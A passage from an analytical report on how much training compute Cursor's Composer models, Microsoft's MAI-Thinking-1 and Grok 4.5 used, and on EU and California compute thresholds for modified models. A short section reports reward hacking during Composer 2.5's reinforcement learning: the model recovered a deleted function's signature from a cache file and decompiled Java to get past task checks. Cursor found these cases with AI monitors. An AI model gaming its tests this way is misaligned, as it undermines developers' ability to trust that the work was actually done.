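That is one possible explanation. In the study by Yue and colleagues, base models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so the comparison depends heavily on the size of K. A best-of-K score can also rise without any new strategy if the model becomes more reliable at the separate steps of a long task, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. The result does show that reinforcement learning on long coding tasks need not reduce coverage. Using fresh tasks throughout probably helped, because Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall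 during a run that reused the same 2,000 problems.

### What changed in Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to solve most of its training tasks during reinforcement learning. The model learns almost nothing from tasks it always solves, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

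For one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and leaves everything else running. The model must rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests check the result. This gives Cursor a verifiable reward without anyone writing a new problem, but it also created loopholes. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these cases using AI agents as monitoring tools.

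Cursor also added feedback on individual mistakes. Rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one wrong tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final score. For such mistakes, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool. Cursor then trained the model to match those probabilities for that turn without the hint. This is on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, except that here the teacher is the same model with a hint.

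Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, and its training again included continued pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a graphic in Cursor's announcement attributed about 85% of the total compute to additional Composer training and reinforcement learning, which leaves about 15% for the base.

### Estimating the totals

Moonshot published enough about Kimi to estimate the base's compute. Kimi K2's pretraining covered 15.5 trillion tokens. The model card for *Kimi K2.5* describes about 15 trillion more on top of the K2 base, so the two runs add up to about 30.5 trillion. With 32 billion active weights, the 6N rule gives

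6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by Cursor's shares gives the totals. All the FLOP figures here are estimates, not numbers that Cursor has published.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base's share, according to Cursor | about 25% | about 15% |
| Base | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Implied total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Implied training by Cursor | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
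| Cursor's training relative to the base | 3 times | 5.7 times |

Sanger described the training as "a 4x scale-up", which fits the first column if he was comparing the total with the base. He could also have meant that Cursor used four times as much reinforcement learning as for its previous model. From Composer 2 to 2.5, the compute for Cursor's own training grew about 1.9-fold while the number of synthetic tasks grew 25-fold, so the number of tasks is again a poor guide to compute.

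The estimate depends on how Cursor rounded its figure and what it counted as the base. If "about a quarter" means anything from 20% to 30%, Composer 2's total lies between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Cursor counted only the 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5 as the base, both totals would be about half as large. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the post-training that Moonshot evidently did, since the published K2.5 can switch between instant answers and longer reasoning.

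Cursor may have been able to do this much training in the time it had. Kimi K2.5 was public by January 29, and Composer 2 came out 49 days later, on March 19. Fitting 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP into 49 days takes about 8,500 processors if each averages 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 17,000 at half that speed. The higher speed is conceivable because Cursor trained on Nvidia's recent Blackwell processors with fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the training would take about 10 million GPU-hours, compared with about 7.1 million for the reinforcement learning of Reflection AI's Beam. That is a very large run for a company that said a month later, when announcing a partnership with SpaceX, that it was "bottlenecked by compute".

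It is harder to account for all of this compute. If continued pretraining used half of it, Cursor would have needed about 47 trillion tokens, roughly 50% more than Moonshot used for both Kimi runs combined. That seems far too many for a dataset that is mostly code, so reinforcement learning probably used the larger share. But at 8N FLOP per token, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would correspond to 70 trillion tokens, or 350 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each. Because Cursor used each task only once, groups of 16 rollouts would require 22 million different tasks.

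One possible explanation is that agents need much more compute per token than the 8N rule allows, because they repeatedly process long files and tool output, and attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Divergent Paths* reports a ratio of about 24 tokens processed during generation for each token trained on. At that ratio, the same compute would cover about 50 million rollouts and 3 million tasks, which is still a lot but more plausible.

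Cursor may instead have been counting GPU-hours rather than FLOP. The midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions suggest that reinforcement learning does half as many FLOP per GPU-hour as pretraining. If that ratio held between Cursor's training and Moonshot's pretraining, the base would account for 40% of the FLOP in Composer 2 and 26% in Composer 2.5. At the extreme of those assumptions, where reinforcement learning is seven times less efficient, the base would account for 70% and 55%, more than Cursor's training. Newer processors and lower precision would raise Cursor's share.

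FLOP still seem the more likely unit, because anyone can calculate Kimi's FLOP from its published size and token counts, whereas Cursor would have needed Moonshot's records to know the GPU-hours. The claim that added training outweighed the base is therefore plausible, and the totals are probably right to within a factor of two or three.

### From "our training" to "a fine-tune"

Robinson attributed three quarters of the compute to "our training", which covers continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) kept this meaning by reporting that the rest came from Cursor's own training, but other accounts changed it.

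TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) omitted the continued pretraining and contrasted the model with one "trained from scratch". It also named the base as Kimi K2 instead of K2.5, which leaves out about half of the base's pretraining. Data Phoenix's *Cursor launches Composer 2, a model more capable, cheaper and faster* correctly called the model "a fine-tuned variant" of Kimi K2.5, but a reader who thinks of fine-tuning as a small last step would guess that the added training was a few percent of the total, rather than the 75% Cursor gives.

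The same thing happened with Composer 2.5. The Decoder kept both parts of Cursor's description, writing that 85% of the compute budget went towards "extra training and reinforcement learning". Handy AI's *Model Drop* called this Cursor's "own RL pipeline and post-training". Creeta repeated the original wording but attributed all the improvement to the "fine-tuning stack". The last two phrases include continued pretraining only if the reader counts it as post-training.

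Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5. TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026) described this increase as "20 times more RL steps". Since steps differ in size, 20 times the compute could mean far fewer than 20 times the steps.

The arithmetic above suggests that most of Composer 2's added compute went to reinforcement learning, so the shortened versions may be roughly right about the amounts. They are less accurate about what made the model good, since Cursor credited the continued pretraining with providing a stronger base for reinforcement learning.

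### How much credit belongs to the base

Cursor can reasonably argue that "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understates its work. If the compute shares Cursor reported are right, it used several times as much compute as Moonshot did in pretraining, and the resulting model behaves quite differently. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, below the 44.2 of Composer 1.5, which Cursor had built from an older base. Switching to a better base was therefore not enough to reach the 61.3 that Cursor's new model scored. VentureBeat agrees that Cursor "didn't just apply a light fine-tune".

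The case for Moonshot is that compute measures the resources each company used, not its contribution to the result. Pretraining on 30.5 trillion tokens gave the model its knowledge of programming languages, libraries and English, so Cursor did not have to train the model on these from scratch. Without that knowledge, Cursor's reinforcement learning would have had almost no successful attempts to build on. Cursor's experiment with Qwen3-Coder also shows that what a model learns beforehand affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

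No percentage can properly divide the credit between the base model and the added training, because each depends on the other. Benchmark scores give a very different split from compute, and the split varies by test. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 59% of Composer 2's result. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 77% (47.3 against 61.7). On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 88% when Cursor ran the test (65.1 against 73.7). Moonshot's own figure for Kimi on that test is 73.0, which would reduce Cursor's improvement to less than a point.

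The gap between 65.1 and 73.0 comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Composer 2 trained in Cursor's harness and Kimi did not, so any comparison in that harness favors Composer 2. This is the right comparison for Cursor's customers, who use the model in that setting, but it overstates the gain in general programming ability. CursorBench is also biased because Cursor's engineers supplied the tasks, although its long assignments and vague instructions are probably closer to real work than the public tests are.

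Moonshot also kept improving its own model, releasing Kimi K2.6 on April 20, a month before Composer 2.5. Handy AI describes K2.6 as having the same base architecture as K2.5. Cursor had started from K2.5, but by May the fair comparison for its work was with K2.6. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that K2.6 led the open models in graduate-level science, difficult questions from many fields, and writing code for research. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and second on both time and cost per task.

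Moonshot and Cursor trained similar networks for different purposes. Moonshot sells a general model and improved it across many subjects, while Cursor trained for one product and could ignore most of what K2.6 is good at. These results make it hard to attribute Composer 2.5's coding ability mainly to the base, or to argue that a base is finished when its developer publishes it. They do not show which company used its compute better.

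### Compute outside the final run

Robinson's figure of one quarter covers only compute "spent on the final model". It excludes the experiments both companies ran to learn what to do, which usually use more compute than the final run.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three AI companies' research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The latter two are Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating data, and models that were never released.

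The figures are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from a rough estimate for one video model, and without the company's video models its share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and because experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Neither Moonshot nor Cursor is among the three companies, but those companies' ratios show how much a comparison of final runs could miss. Suppose a model got 25 units of compute from its base and 75 from later training, and assume for simplicity that dollars and compute are proportional. If final runs were 12% of the base developer's spending and 23% of the second company's, the base would account for about 39% of everything the two spent. With the percentages reversed, it would account for about 15%, though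 its share of the final model's compute would still be 25%.

Cursor's side of this would include Composer 1 and 1.5, through which it developed its environments and self-summarization, and smaller experiments such as the one on Qwen3-Coder. It would also include a large amount of ordinary computing that no FLOP count covers, because the coding environments run on CPUs. During the production run, Cursor used CPUs in four regions and GPUs in three. Each cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

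Moonshot's side would include all the failed attempts before Kimi K2. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from published methods and other companies' models, but their three cases do not settle whether this happens. A company that adopts a finished base can even skip the experiments needed to design the network and choose its pretraining data, and neither the quarter nor the 85% reflects the compute this avoids.

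## MAI-Thinking-1 and Grok 4.5: building a new base instead of adopting one

Adopting Kimi K2.5 let Cursor release a new model within two months, but Cursor also inherited Moonshot's choices of size, network design and training data. Two slower projects in 2026 built new bases instead. Microsoft trained a reasoning model on its own base, and Cursor joined SpaceXAI (xAI's name after it merged with SpaceX) to train a larger model. Both projects described their work as "from scratch", and Microsoft used the phrase to mean more than one thing.

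### Microsoft's base

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a mixture-of-experts model from June 2026 that is about the size of Kimi K2, with 962 billion weights, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Continued pretraining then added 3.55 trillion tokens, 90% of them code, mathematics and science. The 6N rule gives

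6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 20% more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5's base. The processors ran at about 20% of their 16-bit peak, and at that speed the work takes about 20 days, or 3.9 million GPU-hours. The actual run probably took somewhat longer, because the 6N rule ignores attention and large clusters have frequent failures.

Microsoft compared its base model with others by how well each predicts private texts that none of them had seen. The scores are in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model still needs to identify each byte of text, so lower is better. The FLOP figures are estimates from the 6N rule.

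| Base | FLOP | Code | Questions and answers | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's earlier base, 23 billion active | 4.1 × 10^24 | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Thinking-1's base | 7.0 × 10^24 | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

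Microsoft's new base used more than twice as much compute as Kimi K2 and beat it by 0.2% to 1.5%. Microsoft's earlier base had also used more compute than Kimi K2 but lost to it on all four tests. DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download, beat both. The table leaves out Kimi K2.5, the further-trained version that Cursor adopted.

### Reinforcement learning without reasoning examples

Like R1-Zero, MAI-Thinking-1 began reinforcement learning without prior training on worked reasoning from another model. Microsoft also used the instruction DeepSeek had written for R1-Zero.

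The training used GRPO with strict limits on difficulty. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem, and the system dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% were correct. The model then made a group of 128 attempts at each remaining problem, and the system kept the group only if 10% to 80% were correct. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts would almost never pass, since it would need at least 13 successes in 128. Reinforcement learning could therefore start only on problems that Microsoft's base already solved fairly often.

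Microsoft kept the division by the standard deviation, which Olmo 3 and Cursor left out. The limits on difficulty make this less risky because they remove the very lopsided groups, where the division has the largest effect. Microsoft also made the clipping rule adjustable. When the model's choice of tokens becomes too predictable, the rule lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, which should help keep the answers varied.

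Microsoft first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. It trained three specialist models this way: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and other work with tools; and one for helpfulness and safety. It then taught a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

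The largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 GB300 processors: 4,096 generated answers and 768 did the training. A job of that size would have to run for about 33 days to use as many GPU-hours as training the base model did.

Early runs sometimes collapsed when small numerical errors built up. Restarting from a version saved shortly before the collapse often failed, because the weights had gone wrong many steps earlier. Microsoft instead collected about a million of the model's correct solutions, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base on them, and continued reinforcement learning from there. This method, which Microsoft calls self-distillation, also let it move to a newer base without repeating all the earlier reinforcement learning.

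### Three meanings of "from scratch"

The most common meaning is that the developer started from random weights. MAI-Thinking-1 meets this definition, and so does R1-Zero if we count DeepSeek's pretraining of V3. Composer 2.5 doesn't meet it, regardless of how much training Cursor added.

A developer can also mean that the model did not learn from text written by other models. Microsoft used no such text in pretraining or continued pretraining and tried to filter it out of the web pages it collected. But it used a small Qwen model to find near-duplicate documents, and language models to choose which passages to keep from some sources. During reinforcement learning, language models also wrote some of the tasks and graded some of the answers. The claim therefore covers only the text that the base learned to predict.

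Microsoft also says that the model learned to reason "from scratch", meaning that reinforcement learning began without examples of a model's reasoning. But the base model's training data already included a great deal of human reasoning. For continued pretraining, Microsoft selected technical documents that contained analysis rather than simple statements of fact. Once self-distillation began, later runs did start from examples of reasoning by Microsoft's own models.

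| Model | Developer started from random weights | No model-written text in the base | Reinforcement learning began without reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R1-Zero | Yes, counting V3 | No, some web pages contained it | Yes |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Yes | Yes, as far as filtering worked | Yes, in the first runs |
| Composer 2.5 | No | Unknown | No |

Of the systems compared here, only AlphaZero began reinforcement learning from random weights. The reinforcement learning that Microsoft says "starts from scratch" began from weights already trained using about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

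### Is Grok 4.5 the model that Cursor announced?

In May 2026, Cursor announced that it and SpaceXAI were training "a significantly larger model from scratch, using 10x more total compute". On July 8 they released Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes as their first jointly developed model.

Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model and SpaceXAI's V9-Medium are probably the same model. BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* says Cursor was training its model from scratch instead of from an open base, with 10 to 20 times the earlier compute and a release expected within weeks. A post by Elon Musk, reproduced on Backlist, says V9-Medium, a base of the same size, had finished training and was about to begin reinforcement learning. Build Fast with AI's *Grok 4.5 Review*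 (2026) identifies V9 as the base of Grok 4.5.

According to Musk's post, much of the Cursor data was added during "supplementary training". If that means continued pretraining, Cursor contributed mainly to the later stages of training, as it had with Kimi, but this time its partner owned the base model.

The launch announcements are less specific about the base. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the companies trained the model jointly on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers work with AI agents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) adds that training used tens of thousands of GB300 processors and that reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks. Neither announcement says the model was trained from scratch or gives its number of weights or total compute. Handy AI notes that SpaceXAI released it without a model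 card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests.

The tenfold increase is hard to confirm. If Cursor was comparing Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5, which used roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, Grok 4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^26, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, slightly more than V9-Medium, and its pretraining took only about 10^25 FLOP. To use 40 times as much, Grok 4.5 would need far more active weights, far more tokens, an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, or some combination. It could also have used much less compute than announced.

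Grok 4.7, a later model, is another candidate. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the companies trained it on a new base, larger than Grok 4.6's, and The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports Musk's figure of 2.1 trillion weights. That is about twice the size of Kimi K2.5, so it fits "significantly larger" better than 1.5 trillion does. However, the expected release date fits Grok 4.5 better.

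Even if Grok 4.5 started from random weights, its successors do not meet Microsoft's stricter conditions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer stage of supplemental training that included model-generated text. The companies then used Grok 4.5 to write new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft also trains on its own models' solutions, but only after the base is finished.

### What a developer gains by building

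A developer who builds a base can design the network for its own processors. Microsoft alternates layers in which every weight is active with layers that use only 8 of 512 groups of weights. In Microsoft's tests, this design and the more common one, which has such groups in every layer, needed a similar number of FLOP to reach the same quality, but the common design took 22% to 37% more training time on Microsoft's system. A developer who adopts a finished base can improve the software around it but mostly has to keep the design.

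A company that builds its own base also chooses the base's size. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while the standard version of Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 and $2.50. A larger base is therefore not better for every customer, and Cursor kept selling Composer 2.5 and promised more models of its size.

Control over pretraining can make later reinforcement learning more effective. Developers usually lower the learning rate to about 1% of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft AI stopped at 10% because it found this gave better results after reinforcement learning. It also made code 55% of the pretraining tokens, whereas Cursor could shift Kimi towards code only through continued pretraining. The chess study suggests that a better-pretrained base also gains more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

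Companies may also care where the data came from. Microsoft used public and licensed text, followed websites' rules for automated collection, and excluded sites on a US government list of notorious markets for pirated goods. It cannot check another developer's data in the same way. But data that a company collects itself is not always clean. Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that test out of the launch results.

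Microsoft also argues that abilities copied from other companies' models are less robust and harder to steer during long training. It presents this as a design principle, and its closest evidence comes from copying its own models. About a million example solutions were enough to pass on what a model had learned, and using many more risked making the answers so uniform that reinforcement learning had little left to explore. This evidence supports limiting the amount of imitation regardless of who wrote the examples.

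Owning a base also reduces dependence on suppliers. Cursor needed a commercial agreement to use Kimi K2.5. It also sells access to models that run on other companies' servers, and that access is easier to lose. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would cut Cursor off, then reversed the decision in December. A supplier can't switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones or change the license for the next version.

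### What it costs

Saving the compute for pretraining is no longer the best reason to adopt an existing base. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took roughly 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and pretraining a base like Microsoft's would have added only about a fifth to that. When reinforcement learning took 5% as much compute as pretraining, adopting a base saved nearly all of the total. It saves a much smaller share for a company whose later training already uses several times the base's compute.

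The failed and exploratory runs are a larger obstacle. Before the final base, Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens, and two models of that size on about 20 trillion tokens each to compare data mixtures. The three runs took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 6.9 × 10^24 if the longest was a continuation of one of the others. Either way, they took at least about as much compute as the final base. Microsoft also trained several thousand smaller models to choose its data.

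Those small models could be misleading. In one comparison, a mixture with extra science text did better on a science test in small models, and Microsoft expected the same in large ones. In a model with 23 billion active weights, that mixture led early in training, but the mixture with more code overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A developer without the compute for large trials could easily have picked the worse mixture and found out only after the final run.

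Building a new base takes time. Microsoft went through five major versions of its network design, whereas Cursor released Composer 2 about seven weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K2.5. Pretraining also ties up processors that could be used for other things. Axios points out that SpaceXAI leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google and may have to choose between that income and training its own models.

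The finished model may still be worse than one built on an open base. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a hard software engineering test, it scored 52.8%, against 58.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 55.4% for DeepSeek-V4. It was about 20 points behind both on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although Microsoft had not trained it on tasks of that kind. The Kimi and DeepSeek scores come from their developers, so the test conditions may differ. Since Microsoft's base predicted text slightly better than Kimi K2's, much of the gap to K2.6 probably comes from later training, including Kimi's second 15 trillion tokens.

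### Can inherited weights hold a model back?

A developer might also want to start again because old weights resist new learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found an early sign of this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on English text, trained them further on Python code, and compared them with models that learned Python from random weights. They then calculated how much extra Python the second group would have needed to match the first. When Python data was scarce, this amount followed

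data saved by pretraining ∝ (Python data)^0.18 × (number of weights)^0.38

With ten times as much Python data, the saving from pretraining grows only 1.5-fold, so relative to the amount of Python data it falls to about a seventh of what it was. With enough Python data, some small pretrained models ended up slightly worse than those trained from random weights, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called "ossification".

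Kimi, Cursor's base, had already learned a lot of code, so the change of subject was far smaller than from English to Python. The models that showed ossification were also tiny by current standards. Both differences make ossification less of a concern for Cursor, even though its added training was several times larger than Kimi's pretraining. Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 after starting from the same base and training for longer. No published test compares Composer 2.5 with an equally large model trained from random weights on the same data, so a small handicap from starting with Kimi could have gone unnoticed.

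Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. Adding the same amount of random noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer, and fine-tuning can disturb what a model knows in a similar way.

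The 3-trillion-token version was trained on well over 2,000 tokens per weight. Microsoft's base was trained on 967 tokens per active weight but only 35 per weight when all weights are counted, and the figures for Kimi K2.5 are similar. It is unclear which ratio matters for a mixture-of-experts model, so we can't tell from the result for a small, dense model whether either base is close to a harmful ratio.

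Reinforcement learning may also preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it caused less forgetting for the same improvement on a new task. In the chess study, the smallest models were pretrained on up to about 2,650 tokens per weight, and more pretraining still went with faster gains from reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* partly supports Springer and colleagues, since very long pretraining worsened results on some tasks outside mathematics. Microsoft's choice of a higher final learning rate also suggests that how pretraining ends affects how well a model learns afterwards.

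The evidence so far gives developers little reason to discard a large base just because it has had a lot of training. Microsoft's collapsed runs are a clearer case of weights not worth keeping, but unstable reinforcement learning caused the damage, not pretraining. Self-distillation also makes it easier to switch bases later. A developer can begin reinforcement learning on an adopted base, save the correct solutions, and later use them to teach its own base, trained from random weights, if the license allows it.

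## European and Californian law: when a modified model counts as a new one

A company that further trains an adopted base model can also take on legal duties for the result. The European Union and California both use training compute to decide who has these duties. In the EU, a company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if its added training uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. California instead counts the original and added training together, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. On the estimates given earlier, Composer 2 would easily exceed the EU threshold but fall well short of California's.

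### One third of the original

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The act recognizes that companies can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but it doesn't specify how much modification that takes, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

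The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models). As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses

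compute for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

The Commission treats fine-tuning as just one kind of modification, so it makes no difference whether a company calls its work fine-tuning, continued pretraining or reinforcement learning.

For Kimi K2.5, whose base model took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company would reach it with about 10 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, or nearly 8 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning at 8N FLOP per token. The hypothetical run of one million tasks described at the beginning would have to be about 24 times larger to reach it.

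The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same added data takes more compute. Under a fixed threshold, a modest change to a very large model would count as more significant than a thorough retraining of a small one.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of the compute at which the Commission would presume the original model to belong to its legal category.

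| Original model | Compute that marks the category | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 10^23 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback threshold is usually much lower. If nobody could estimate Kimi K2.5's compute, and the model did not count as having systemic risk, the threshold would fall from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The hypothetical run would then exceed it, even though it uses only 1.4% of the base model's compute. Companies therefore have good reason to find out how much compute was used to train their base model.

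The one-third test applies only when a different company does the later training. The Commission considers everything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run to be part of the same model's life. Moonshot almost doubled Kimi K2's training compute to make K2.5, but under this rule the two are one model. If another company had added the same 15 trillion tokens, its training would have far exceeded the threshold. If OpenAI did build o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, they would all count as the same model as GPT-4o, however much reinforcement learning OpenAI added.

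### Duties and enforcement

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes. It must describe the modification and the new training data, have a copyright policy for that data, and publish a summary of the data. If the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, companies mostly need this documentation for other reasons.

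The duties are heavier when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

These rules are still in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, but none of the eight changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) affects the one-third test. DLA Piper, another law firm, confirms that the rules for general-purpose models remain. The Commission's guidelines appear unchanged since July 2025. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

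The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

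### Rollouts and teacher models

Whether a modification exceeds one third can depend on what counts as training compute. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This clearly includes the training passes in reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, however, and a company could argue that generating them only produces data.

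To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader compute total. It includes the compute for generating private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. By the same reasoning, rollouts should count toward this total, including those in dead groups.

Under the 8N rule, leaving out generation lowers the total by only a quarter. For agents the reduction can be much larger. In *Divergent Paths*, generation accounts for 89% of the FLOP, so leaving it out would cut the total to about a ninth.

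Distillation creates a bigger gap, because the guidelines don't require developers to count the compute used to train a teacher model. A company could adopt a base model, use most of its compute to train specialist models, and distill them into one general model, as DeepSeek did with V4. The compute for the specialists' reinforcement learning would apparently not count towards the one-third threshold, even though it produced most of the new ability. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change.

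Even a careful estimate can leave the result uncertain. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the figures for the base and the modification were off by up to that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62% when the reported ratio is one third.

The guidelines also suggest estimating compute as 6 × total parameters × tokens, but only for some dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Applying this formula by mistake to Kimi K2.5, which is not dense, would give about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is thirty times the estimate based on active weights and enough to cross California's threshold.

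### California's running total

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes this total as cumulative compute.

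If a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. That makes it a frontier model, although neither stage would have reached the threshold alone. The law counts compute used for reinforcement learning and does not limit this to weight updates, so rollouts probably count too.

SB 53 is less clear when two companies share the work. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold of 10^26, but neither company used that much itself. The second company is a frontier developer only if the base model's compute counts as its own. The definition of a frontier model supports counting it, since it includes the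 original training run, but the phrase "has used" suggests counting only what the company used itself.

Frontier developers must publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. The law gives no figure for "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their framework how they decide when a modification requires a new report.

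SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must follow any definition in federal law as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was still a proposal when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with SB 53, and it covered a narrower range of harms, those that were a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

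### The tests applied to R1 and Composer 2

The table applies both rules to two earlier cases and an invented one. The results illustrate the arithmetic and are not legal findings. The FLOP figures are estimates, and DeepSeek's 5% is a share of GPU-hours.

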